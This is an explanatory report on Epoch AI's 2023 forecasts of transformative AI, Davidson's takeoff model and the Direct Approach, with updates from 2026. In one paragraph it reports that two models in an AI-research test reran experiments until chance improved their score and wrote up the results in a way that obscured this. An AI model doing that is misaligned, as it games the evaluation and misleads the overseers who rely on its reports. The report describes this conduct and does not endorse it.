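# Epoch AI in early 2023: the Direct Approach and forecasts of transformative AI after ChatGPT

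## Epoch in January 2023 and its review of AI timeline forecasts

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Since about 2020, a small community of researchers has used explicit quantitative models to forecast when it will arrive. Many of those models depend heavily on the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Epoch, a research group now called Epoch AI, collects data on that computation and uses it to forecast AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the next six months, Epoch reviewed the existing forecasts, coded the Full Takeoff Model, an economic model of AI takeoff, with the researcher Tom Davidson, and published its own forecasting method, the Direct Approach, supported by trend data on computing and cost.

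Seven people founded Epoch in April 2022. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists its two goals as studying trends in machine learning and forecasting TAI. By February 2023, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* (2023), the group had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and had received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. It was seeking another $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023 to expand its research on what drives AI progress and when key capabilities will arrive. Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant, of $6.92 million, later in 2023.

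### Compute and the bio anchors recipe

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. These numbers are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use three orders of magnitude more compute.

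Raw training compute understates progress because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by counting the FLOP that the algorithms of a fixed base year would need for the same result. If a new algorithm does with one operation what took three in the base year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

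Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast on this quantity. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report that forecasters usually call "bio anchors", she first asked how much effective compute would be enough to train a transformative model. Nobody knew, so she took guesses from biology. One anchor is the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution performed in producing that brain. For the others, she started from the number of parameters in the human brain or genome and estimated the compute needed to train a neural network of matching size. That amount depends heavily on how long the network must work on a task before it gets useful feedback. The estimates run from 10²⁴ FLOP, the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵², the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted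 them and combined them into a single probability distribution over the training requirement.

The other three ingredients are what developers will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how fast algorithms improve. Together they determine how much effective compute the largest training run can use in a given year. The chance of TAI by that year is the share of the requirement distribution below that amount. With Cotra's inputs, the chance is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

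### Ten forecasts, two kinds

In January 2023 Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla published a literature review for Epoch AI that compared bio anchors with nine other forecasts. They classed five of the ten as model-based, meaning that the forecast came from an explicit calculation. The other five were judgment-based, meaning that individuals or groups stated probabilities after weighing whatever they thought relevant, sometimes including the models. They also divided the models into inside-view models, which are based on the details of how AI or brains work, and outside-view models, which leave out most of those details and rely on base rates. Bio anchors is an inside-view model. Among the outside-view models, Epoch's staff gave the highest rating to one by Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy.

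In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what this person should believe about the coming decades.

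A first answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n straight failures, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in every one of the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels down to 65/81, or 80%, leaving a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule works badly at the start of the series. For the scientists at Dartmouth, who had no failures yet on record, it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022).

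Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, based on the record of other ambitious technologies, of inventions that transformed work and society, and of famous mathematical conjectures. He favored a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 per calendar year, with 1/300 in the middle. In the simplest version of his framework, a first-trial probability of 1/X falls to 1/(X + n) after n failures, so 1/300 in 1956 becomes 1/364 after 2020. The same cancelling product gives a 363/379 chance of sixteen more failures, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

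A trial can also be defined by growth in research inputs instead of by calendar year. If each 1% increase in accumulated researcher-years counts as a trial, the figure rises to 8%; if each 1% increase in the largest training compute does, it rises to 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so a few years contain many trials. Davidson's central estimate starts with 30% weight on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts those weights for the failures to date. The result is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which is why the median falls after 2100. He thought other assumptions could reasonably give anything from 1% to 18% by 2036. Most of that spread comes from the first-trial probability, which depends on a subjective choice of comparisons.

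The third forecast, from a forecasting team called Samotsvety, has no comparable model to examine. Eight members with strong records in forecasting contests each gave probabilities of AGI by certain years. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. The judges in such a test try in good faith to identify the machine. Individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060, and Samotsvety's own average was 2041. Epoch fitted a curve to each member's answers, combined the curves, and got 2043. The team's record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, so it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

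Of the remaining seven forecasts, three are models and four are judgments. The insights-based model extrapolates the historical rate of major AI discoveries linearly. The whole brain emulation model estimates when the hardware, funding, scanning technology and neuroscience needed to simulate a human brain will all be available. "Phase transitions" starts from the economist Robin Hanson's work on how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to faster growth. The judgments include a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which 738 machine learning researchers answered (17% of those contacted), and the pooled predictions of 314 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The other two come from individuals: Cotra, in a personal update on her own model, and Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy.

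| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | | |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| *Judgments* | | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
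| Cotra, personal | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |

Some of these numbers are Epoch's interpolations and can be misleading. Karnofsky had written that TAI was more than 10% likely by 2036, about 50% likely by 2060 and about two-thirds likely by 2100. Epoch fitted a curve to only the 2060 and 2100 estimates, which gave a 24% chance of TAI by 2030. Epoch warned that this extrapolation would miss important parts of his view.

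The ten forecasts are also not independent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, produced four of them. Cotra's personal dates come from her own model with new inputs, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the list. Agreement among the judgments is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had worked independently.

### How the averages came out at 2089 and 2045

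Eight members of Epoch's staff weighted the five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially right, then weighted the five judgments by how well calibrated they thought each forecaster was. Among the models, bio anchors got an average weight of 0.50, though individual weights ranged from 0.14 to 0.83, and semi-informative priors got 0.28. Among the judgments, Samotsvety got the highest weight, 0.40. The weighted median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments.

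Epoch used a different averaging rule for each group. For the models it took a weighted linear average of probabilities, on the reasoning that the models start from rival assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the overall chance of TAI is the chance that each set is right times the chance of TAI given that set, summed over all five. With the printed figures for 2050 the sum is:

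0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% = 28.9%

The published table has 27%. Rounding in the weights doesn't explain the difference, since averaging the eight individual rows directly gives bio anchors a weight of 0.52 and raises the sum to nearly 30%. A better explanation is in the review's appendix. Epoch first fitted a Gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each forecast and then averaged the curves, which need not pass through the points printed in the table. The same hand calculation comes out below the published figures for 2030 (6%, against 8%) and 2100 (51%, against 54%), as expected from curves that only approximate their points.

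Epoch combined the judgments by taking the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each forecaster's probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), raises those odds to the power of the forecaster's weight, multiplies the results together, and converts the product back into a probability. Epoch reasoned that each forecaster had already weighed everything, so the task was to pool their information instead of choosing between rival assumptions. Applied to the printed figures for 2050, the method gives odds of 1.34, or a probability of 57%, which matches the published value.

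Applying the geometric rule to the models' printed figures for 2050 would give 24% instead of 29%. Epoch AI cautioned that the model aggregate was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of averaging. The linear average's 90th percentile is the year 3022, because the outside-view models leave so much probability for later centuries.

Epoch posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter argued that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI. Because the world gets TAI as soon as any route succeeds, the commenter said, a fixed weight on that model does not capture what a person who believes in several routes should expect. An Epoch author replied that the outside-view models already cover brain emulation implicitly. That is a fair point, but it implies that the five models overlap, whereas the linear formula assumes they are mutually exclusive.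 Another reader noted that the two medians are 44 years apart and asked how to weigh one group against the other. The review gave no combined figure.

### What ChatGPT changed

Almost all the forecasts in the review predate ChatGPT. Cotra's model dates from 2020, Davidson's from 2021, and the AI Impacts survey from 2022. Epoch took the Metaculus figure on October 11, 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release. Only Samotsvety's forecast came after the release. Epoch asked the team for new numbers, and the team met on January 21, 2023. Epoch had first published the review with Samotsvety's older forecast, and then replaced those figures throughout.

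Samotsvety's earlier forecast, from September 2022, had put AGI at 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. The January average was 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a 50% chance by around 2041. Samotsvety gave several reasons for the shift. Its members had spent more time on the question, including considering whether the arguments they encountered mostly favored early dates. Some still gave substantial weight to Laplace's law and semi-informative priors, but the group had moved toward picturing progress year by year and asking what might slow it, such as a war over Taiwan. They had also spent time using the latest systems, had watched others build applications on them, and had seen Microsoft negotiate a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. An outside-view model does not take such evidence into account, so part of the shift would have followed from the change in method alone. They did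 not mention ChatGPT by name, and their account does not separate its effect from that of the change in method.

### The same forecasts in 2026

Bio anchors has had the most thorough retrospective. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares its inputs with what happened. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she underestimated algorithmic progress, which she had said was the component she had studied least. Her main source was a paper showing that the computation needed to match one 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress than that for a transformative model. Her estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency would grow by roughly 30% a year, but Epoch's later data show it tripling each year. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

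At constant growth, the number of years needed to close a gap is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold yearly growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Davidson's later takeoff model sets its requirement in the same way as bio anchors, and with Epoch's newer inputs it gives a date of about 2030.

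Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, had earlier guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she had made the forecast overconfident by using fixed numbers instead of distributions for the rates of progress. A reply to the post-mortem, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, instead places the failure in the training requirement, which it considers the hard part of the problem. Unlike the growth rates, the requirement cannot be checked against data, at least until someone trains a transformative model, so the good date from corrected inputs does not yet show that the anchors were right. Cotra also set a higher bar than most. Her report required AI capable of raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, and a system that meets a looser definition of AGI in 2030 could still fall short of it.

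The forecast from Davidson's framework has barely changed, by design. In the calendar-year version, five more years without AGI lower the chance of it arriving in the next year from 1/364 to 1/369, and advances short of AGI don't change the estimate.

The Metaculus community's median forecast for the first general AI system was 2039 when Epoch recorded it. In the second half of 2026, the median was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A companion question with a lower bar shows that such shifts are not always improvements. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that its median fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. That date has passed, and the median is now September 2027.

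The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, a near successor to the AI Impacts survey. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if so. AGI here means a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Because the 2050 median is conditional on that agreement, it isn't directly comparable with the earlier survey's 2059. An unconditional 50% chance corresponds to the 62.5% point of the conditional distribution, which falls somewhere between 2050 and the panel's 75% point of 2065. This rough estimate suggests that expert forecasts have hardly changed since the earlier survey.

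The closest follow-up to Samotsvety's forecast is the work of Eli Lifland, one of its leaders, who contributed to the 2023 exercise and later joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group forecasts a narrower milestone than AGI, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward by a similar amount. The group still forecasts by effective compute, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a requirement based on the measured length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, whereas Cotra based hers on the brain.

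Forecasts moved both earlier and later between 2023 and 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked forecasters who had published at least two dated predictions, including Cotra and Lifland. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu, another of Epoch's founders, did not. Several, including Lifland and the Metaculus community, moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, made predictions for the year on January 14, 2026. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she judged the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

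## January to June 2023: the takeoff model built with Tom Davidson

Bio anchors assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at a pace unaffected by AI until the training requirement can be met. But AI that falls well short of the requirement might still write code, help design chips and earn money for larger training runs, all of which would speed up the arrival of the next system. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added this feedback to the forecast. He posted a draft in January 2023, and the final report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, came out on June 27.

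The argument, assumptions and preferred inputs behind the Full Takeoff Model are Davidson's. Epoch coded the model, ran the experiments and built a website where anyone can change the inputs, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains.

### What counts as automating a task

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For example, working out why a pipe leaks is a cognitive task, even though a plumber has to be there to fix it.

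AI can "readily perform" a task if organizations would profit from rearranging their work to use it, and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. It can "readily automate" the task if there are also enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. Neither definition requires that anyone has deployed the AI.

The percentages are weighted by pay. In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, a task's weight is the money people earned while doing it in 2020, divided by the money they earned across all tasks. If people earned 3% of that total while writing email, automating email would count as 3%. Davidson chose 20% as a starting point somewhat arbitrarily. He estimated that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, half of which goes to workers. He acknowledged that the percentage is hard to measure in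 practice.

### The loop, step by step

The simulation advances in small steps of time. At each step it first works out the size of the largest training run from the same three ingredients as bio anchors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

With more investment, developers can buy more chips or use a larger share of the world's chips for one run, and they can fund research that improves the chips and the algorithms. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software research, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He also assumed that investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the labor and equipment going into hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead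 of 4%, and the largest run's share of the world's chips triples each year until it reaches a cap.

The model then converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess was that 10³⁶ FLOP, using 2020 algorithms, would be enough to train AI that can perform all of them (his definition of AGI), and that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20%. The model interpolates between those points. The gap of four orders of magnitude is a judgment based on weak and conflicting evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about two. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

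Next, automation raises output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labor on each remaining task. If the AIs keep pace on their tasks, total output doubles. Adding more AIs raises it further, but only up to a point, because the tasks people still do become a bottleneck. Davidson modeled this with a standard economic formula, in which a parameter ρ sets how well plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. When AI automates a share x of tasks, output grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ. Davidson guessed that ρ is −0.5, which makes the power 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and 1.95.

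The same formula applies to research, where the extra output is faster progress in chips and algorithms. That progress and a richer economy make the next training run larger, and the cycle repeats.

Physical equipment sets a second limit, because neither people nor AI can do the work of a machine tool. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent limit is the computing power available for experiments. The computing power needed to run the AIs, by contrast, rarely matters in the model. At Davidson's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, one AGI working 2,000 hours a year would use about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly thirteen orders of magnitude less than its training used.

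### Takeoff times

Dividing the gap by a growth rate gives a first estimate. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, four orders of magnitude take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. Davidson got this rate from human investment alone. Growth starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falls to about 0.4 when developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. The full simulation includes further bottlenecks, which raise the estimate to about twelve years. Adding AI's own contribution then lowers it to about five.

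The 10.7-fold yearly growth in Epoch's later data is about one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, crossing the same gap would take just under four years without help from AI, provided spending could keep rising as fast.

Because most of the inputs are guesses, Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs, drawing the inputs for each run at random between a conservative and an aggressive value. Epoch redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. A second set of runs used a much lower training requirement, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

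| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff time, if full automation comes by 2100* | | | |
| Main simulation | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Lower training requirement | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |
| *Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks* | | | |
| Main simulation | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
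| Lower training requirement | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

Davidson's own range is wider because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and the ordinary delays of developing and deploying AI. The median date of 2043 is about ten years earlier than bio anchors gives with the same distribution of requirements. Most of the difference comes from AI speeding up its own development.

For a fixed training requirement, a wider gap makes the takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help with research.

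### The playground and Kokotajlo's run

The website's "playground" lets users enter their own inputs and see the results in graphs and tables. The site also has four reports: the main Monte Carlo analysis, the version with a lower training requirement, a comparison of several scenarios, and an analysis of which inputs matter most. For the last, Epoch moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for many researchers working in parallel, and the returns to software research.

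Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, ran the playground with his own inputs. He lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, and narrowed the gap to two orders of magnitude. In that scenario, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. Kokotajlo chose these inputs to match a story he had written almost two years earlier, so the run is not independent evidence for 2028. Still, his change to the software assumptions has held up well. Davidson had deliberately assumed that software efficiency for AGI would double only every 2.5 years, which was slower than most measurements suggested. Epoch later estimated a threefold gain each year, which means a doubling in under eight months.

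Astral Codex Ten, reviewing the report in 2023, found that most changes to the model moved the acceleration earlier or later without changing the shape of the curve. The curve did flatten when extra researchers were assumed to be almost useless, and under the playground's "conservative" preset. The same review called the model's wake-up date of around 2034 far too late, because investors had begun investing heavily in AI within months of the draft.

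### Objections and replies

The most important objection concerned the training requirement. One reader of the draft estimated that most AI safety researchers would put it within two orders of magnitude of 10³¹ FLOP, which would leave Davidson's 10³⁶ far out in the tail. The reader suspected that Open Philanthropy had treated Cotra's weighting of the biological anchors as a justified default when it was closer to an arbitrary choice. Davidson acknowledges in his report that his median is high compared with some. Running the simulation with the reader's lower requirement gives a median date of 2033, though this doesn't settle which requirement is right. Epoch's Direct Approach, published that spring, offered a way to estimate the requirement without biology.

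Another reader asked how humans could ever hand over all of AI research. The reader argued that as AI does more of the work, people's remaining work is increasingly to check it, and that a company that no longer needed to check would already have solved much of the problem of making AI trustworthy. Davidson agreed that trust could be a bottleneck, but replied that companies might get by with narrow systems that check one another, or might go ahead without good grounds for trust. He added that he was forecasting AI that *could* readily automate research, so a system held back only by distrust would still count.

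That last reply defends the milestone but not the feedback loop, because research speeds up only when AI does the work, and the model includes no lag between developing an AI and using it. There is now some evidence of the problem the reader described. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

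The model allows one year between a new chip design and its commercial release, but new designs sometimes need new factories, and those factories need machines which also have to be built. Davidson accepted that the delay could be longer. His one year was an average over improvements that need new factories and those that don't, and even after release, manufacturers need months or years to make enough chips to matter. He said longer delays would make software relatively more important.

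Some researchers reject the framework altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of a sudden takeoff, thinks a new kind of AI could make calculations about training compute irrelevant. Davidson found the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing and put the chance of a substantial one near the human level at about 6%.

### Successor models

Davidson considered his treatment of investment crude, since spending in the model simply speeds up at the wake-up point. Epoch AI released a successor, GATE, in March 2025. It keeps the chain from compute to automated tasks to economic output, but calculates how much investment would be worthwhile at each point, given the future output it would bring and the cost of expanding quickly. This makes the spending path consistent with the rest of the model, though real investors may be less farsighted than the model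 assumes.

Davidson, who moved to the research organization Forethought, and Daniel Eth examined the software half of the loop in 2025. They asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed stock of chips. Broadly, it can if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, because the improved AI then adds even more effort in the next round. Davidson's 2023 estimate was 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, only just above the threshold of one. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, also includes AI's effect on AI research in its forecasts.

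### AI doing AI research in 2026

The researchers whom Epoch AI's David Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two tests in 2026 fit that expectation. In one, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

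In the other test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured this. Newer models that had probably learned of the human method in training still fell short of it. The test covers only one project, but the project is demanding because it runs from the first idea to the finished result.

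Anthropic's figures give a very different impression. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated them on an automation scale that Epoch AI had proposed.

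The 26% is close to the 32% in Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026, but the two numbers measure different things. Davidson's model counts a task as automated only when AI can replace the people doing it, whereas at the level just below full autonomy on the scale, AI does most of a task while people supervise. On this point Anthropic's figure overstates automation in Davidson's sense. It could also understate it, because it covers only what Claude does now, not what Claude could do after a year of reorganization. Anthropic's task list also dates from July 2026, when AI had already changed what its staff spent their time on, while Davidson's task weights stay fixed at 2020 pay.

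Epoch AI has begun a list that is closer to the input the model requires. The list, published in June 2026, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. Epoch used its own judgment to score each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Another measure is the speed of research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In Davidson's formula, automating 26% of research tasks would multiply research output by 1.35 to 2.5, a range that includes a doubling. The comparison is rough, because work that Claude leads under supervision is not fully automated, and more chips or staff could also have contributed. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic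 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

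## February to April 2023: the Direct Approach to estimating training compute

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch proposed estimating training compute requirements from measurements of language models instead of from biology. Barnett named this the Direct Approach. He and Besiroglu objected that bio anchors had many free variables and that its estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. The bio anchors method also forecast only human-level AI, not earlier milestones, so nobody could test it on existing systems.

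The Direct Approach assumes that if experts cannot distinguish a model's work from that of humans, the model is at least as competent as those humans. If experts cannot tell a model's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, for example, the model must be at least as good at mathematics, because otherwise they could identify its papers by their mistakes. The reverse does not hold, since a Go program can beat every human while playing moves no human would choose. Imitating people is therefore one way to reach human-level performance, and other ways may need less compute, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the training requirement.

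### From training loss to a judge's verdict

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its cross-entropy loss measures how badly it does this. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better.

A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

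L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only E. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face.

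Information theory divides the loss in the same way. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the true distribution of text plus the KL divergence, the extra loss from the model's probabilities differing from the true ones. If E is the entropy, the sum of the other two terms, called the "reducible loss", is the KL divergence.

The KL divergence also determines how quickly a judge can identify the writer. An ideal judge knows both distributions exactly and starts with even odds that a text came from a human or the model. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities for that token. This is the same as adding the logarithm of the ratio to the logarithm of the odds, and the KL divergence is the average amount each token adds in favor of the correct answer.

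Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the judge needs 2.2 nats of evidence in one direction. A tenth of the verdicts will be wrong, so the average evidence for the truth at the end is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. This gives

expected tokens = 1.76 ÷ KL divergence

and halving the KL divergence doubles the text the judge needs.

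Human judges need more text than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divided the evidence by a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs. A factor of 50 could mean that a person reacts a fiftieth as strongly to every token, or reacts fully but notices only one token in 50. The two are equivalent on average.

They called the resulting number of tokens the model's k-performance. In their chess example, which counts moves instead of tokens, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so the program should play at about grandmaster level.

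### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind built Chinchilla to test their results. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the two reducible terms 0.08 and 0.16. Before rounding, they sum to about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge would therefore recognize Chinchilla's writing after about 7 tokens, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 350, or roughly 260 words.

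Epoch chose writing scientific papers as a transformative task. The average paper had 8.4 pages, which is about 4,200 words or 5,600 tokens. The KL divergence must fall to 1.76 × 53 ÷ 5,600, or 0.017 nats, for a judge with a slowdown of 53 to need that many tokens. That is a fifteenth of Chinchilla's KL divergence.

The last step converts this into compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and for any budget C there is a best division between a larger model and more data. With that division, the fitted formula becomes

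reducible loss ≈ 814 ÷ (C/6)^0.154

Setting the loss to 0.017 gives a C of roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 35 million times Chinchilla's training compute.

Because the exponent is small, the compute estimate is very sensitive to the inputs. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 3 million (10^6.5) times as much compute. The estimate rises by the same factor if the text is ten times longer or the judge is ten times quicker.

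### Choosing the text and the judge

Epoch's staff supplied both inputs in an internal poll. Their distribution for the slowdown factor had a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 290. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* describes this factor as perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. Their distribution for the required k-performance had a median of about 21,000 tokens, with a 15th percentile of about 3,100 and an 85th percentile of about 142,000. With both medians, the formula gives about 10³⁵ FLOP.

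Barnett's central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. He suggested choosing the slowdown factor based on what Chinchilla could do. Someone who thought the model could reason coherently for the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post would pick a number between 10 and 50. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* later summarized the method's estimate as 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ effective FLOP, with 2024 as the base year for algorithms.

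The polled inputs also put some probability on requirements below 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, which would mean that TAI might already exist. To address this, Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that the yearly chance of TAI rises smoothly with the size of the largest training run. Each year without TAI then lowers the probability of requirements somewhat above 10²⁵ FLOP as well as below it. Deleting only the part of the distribution below 10²⁵ would have left a requirement just above it looking as plausible as before.

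Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch made another adjustment in July 2023, moving every requirement closer to 10²⁵. It kept five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so 10³² became 10³⁰.

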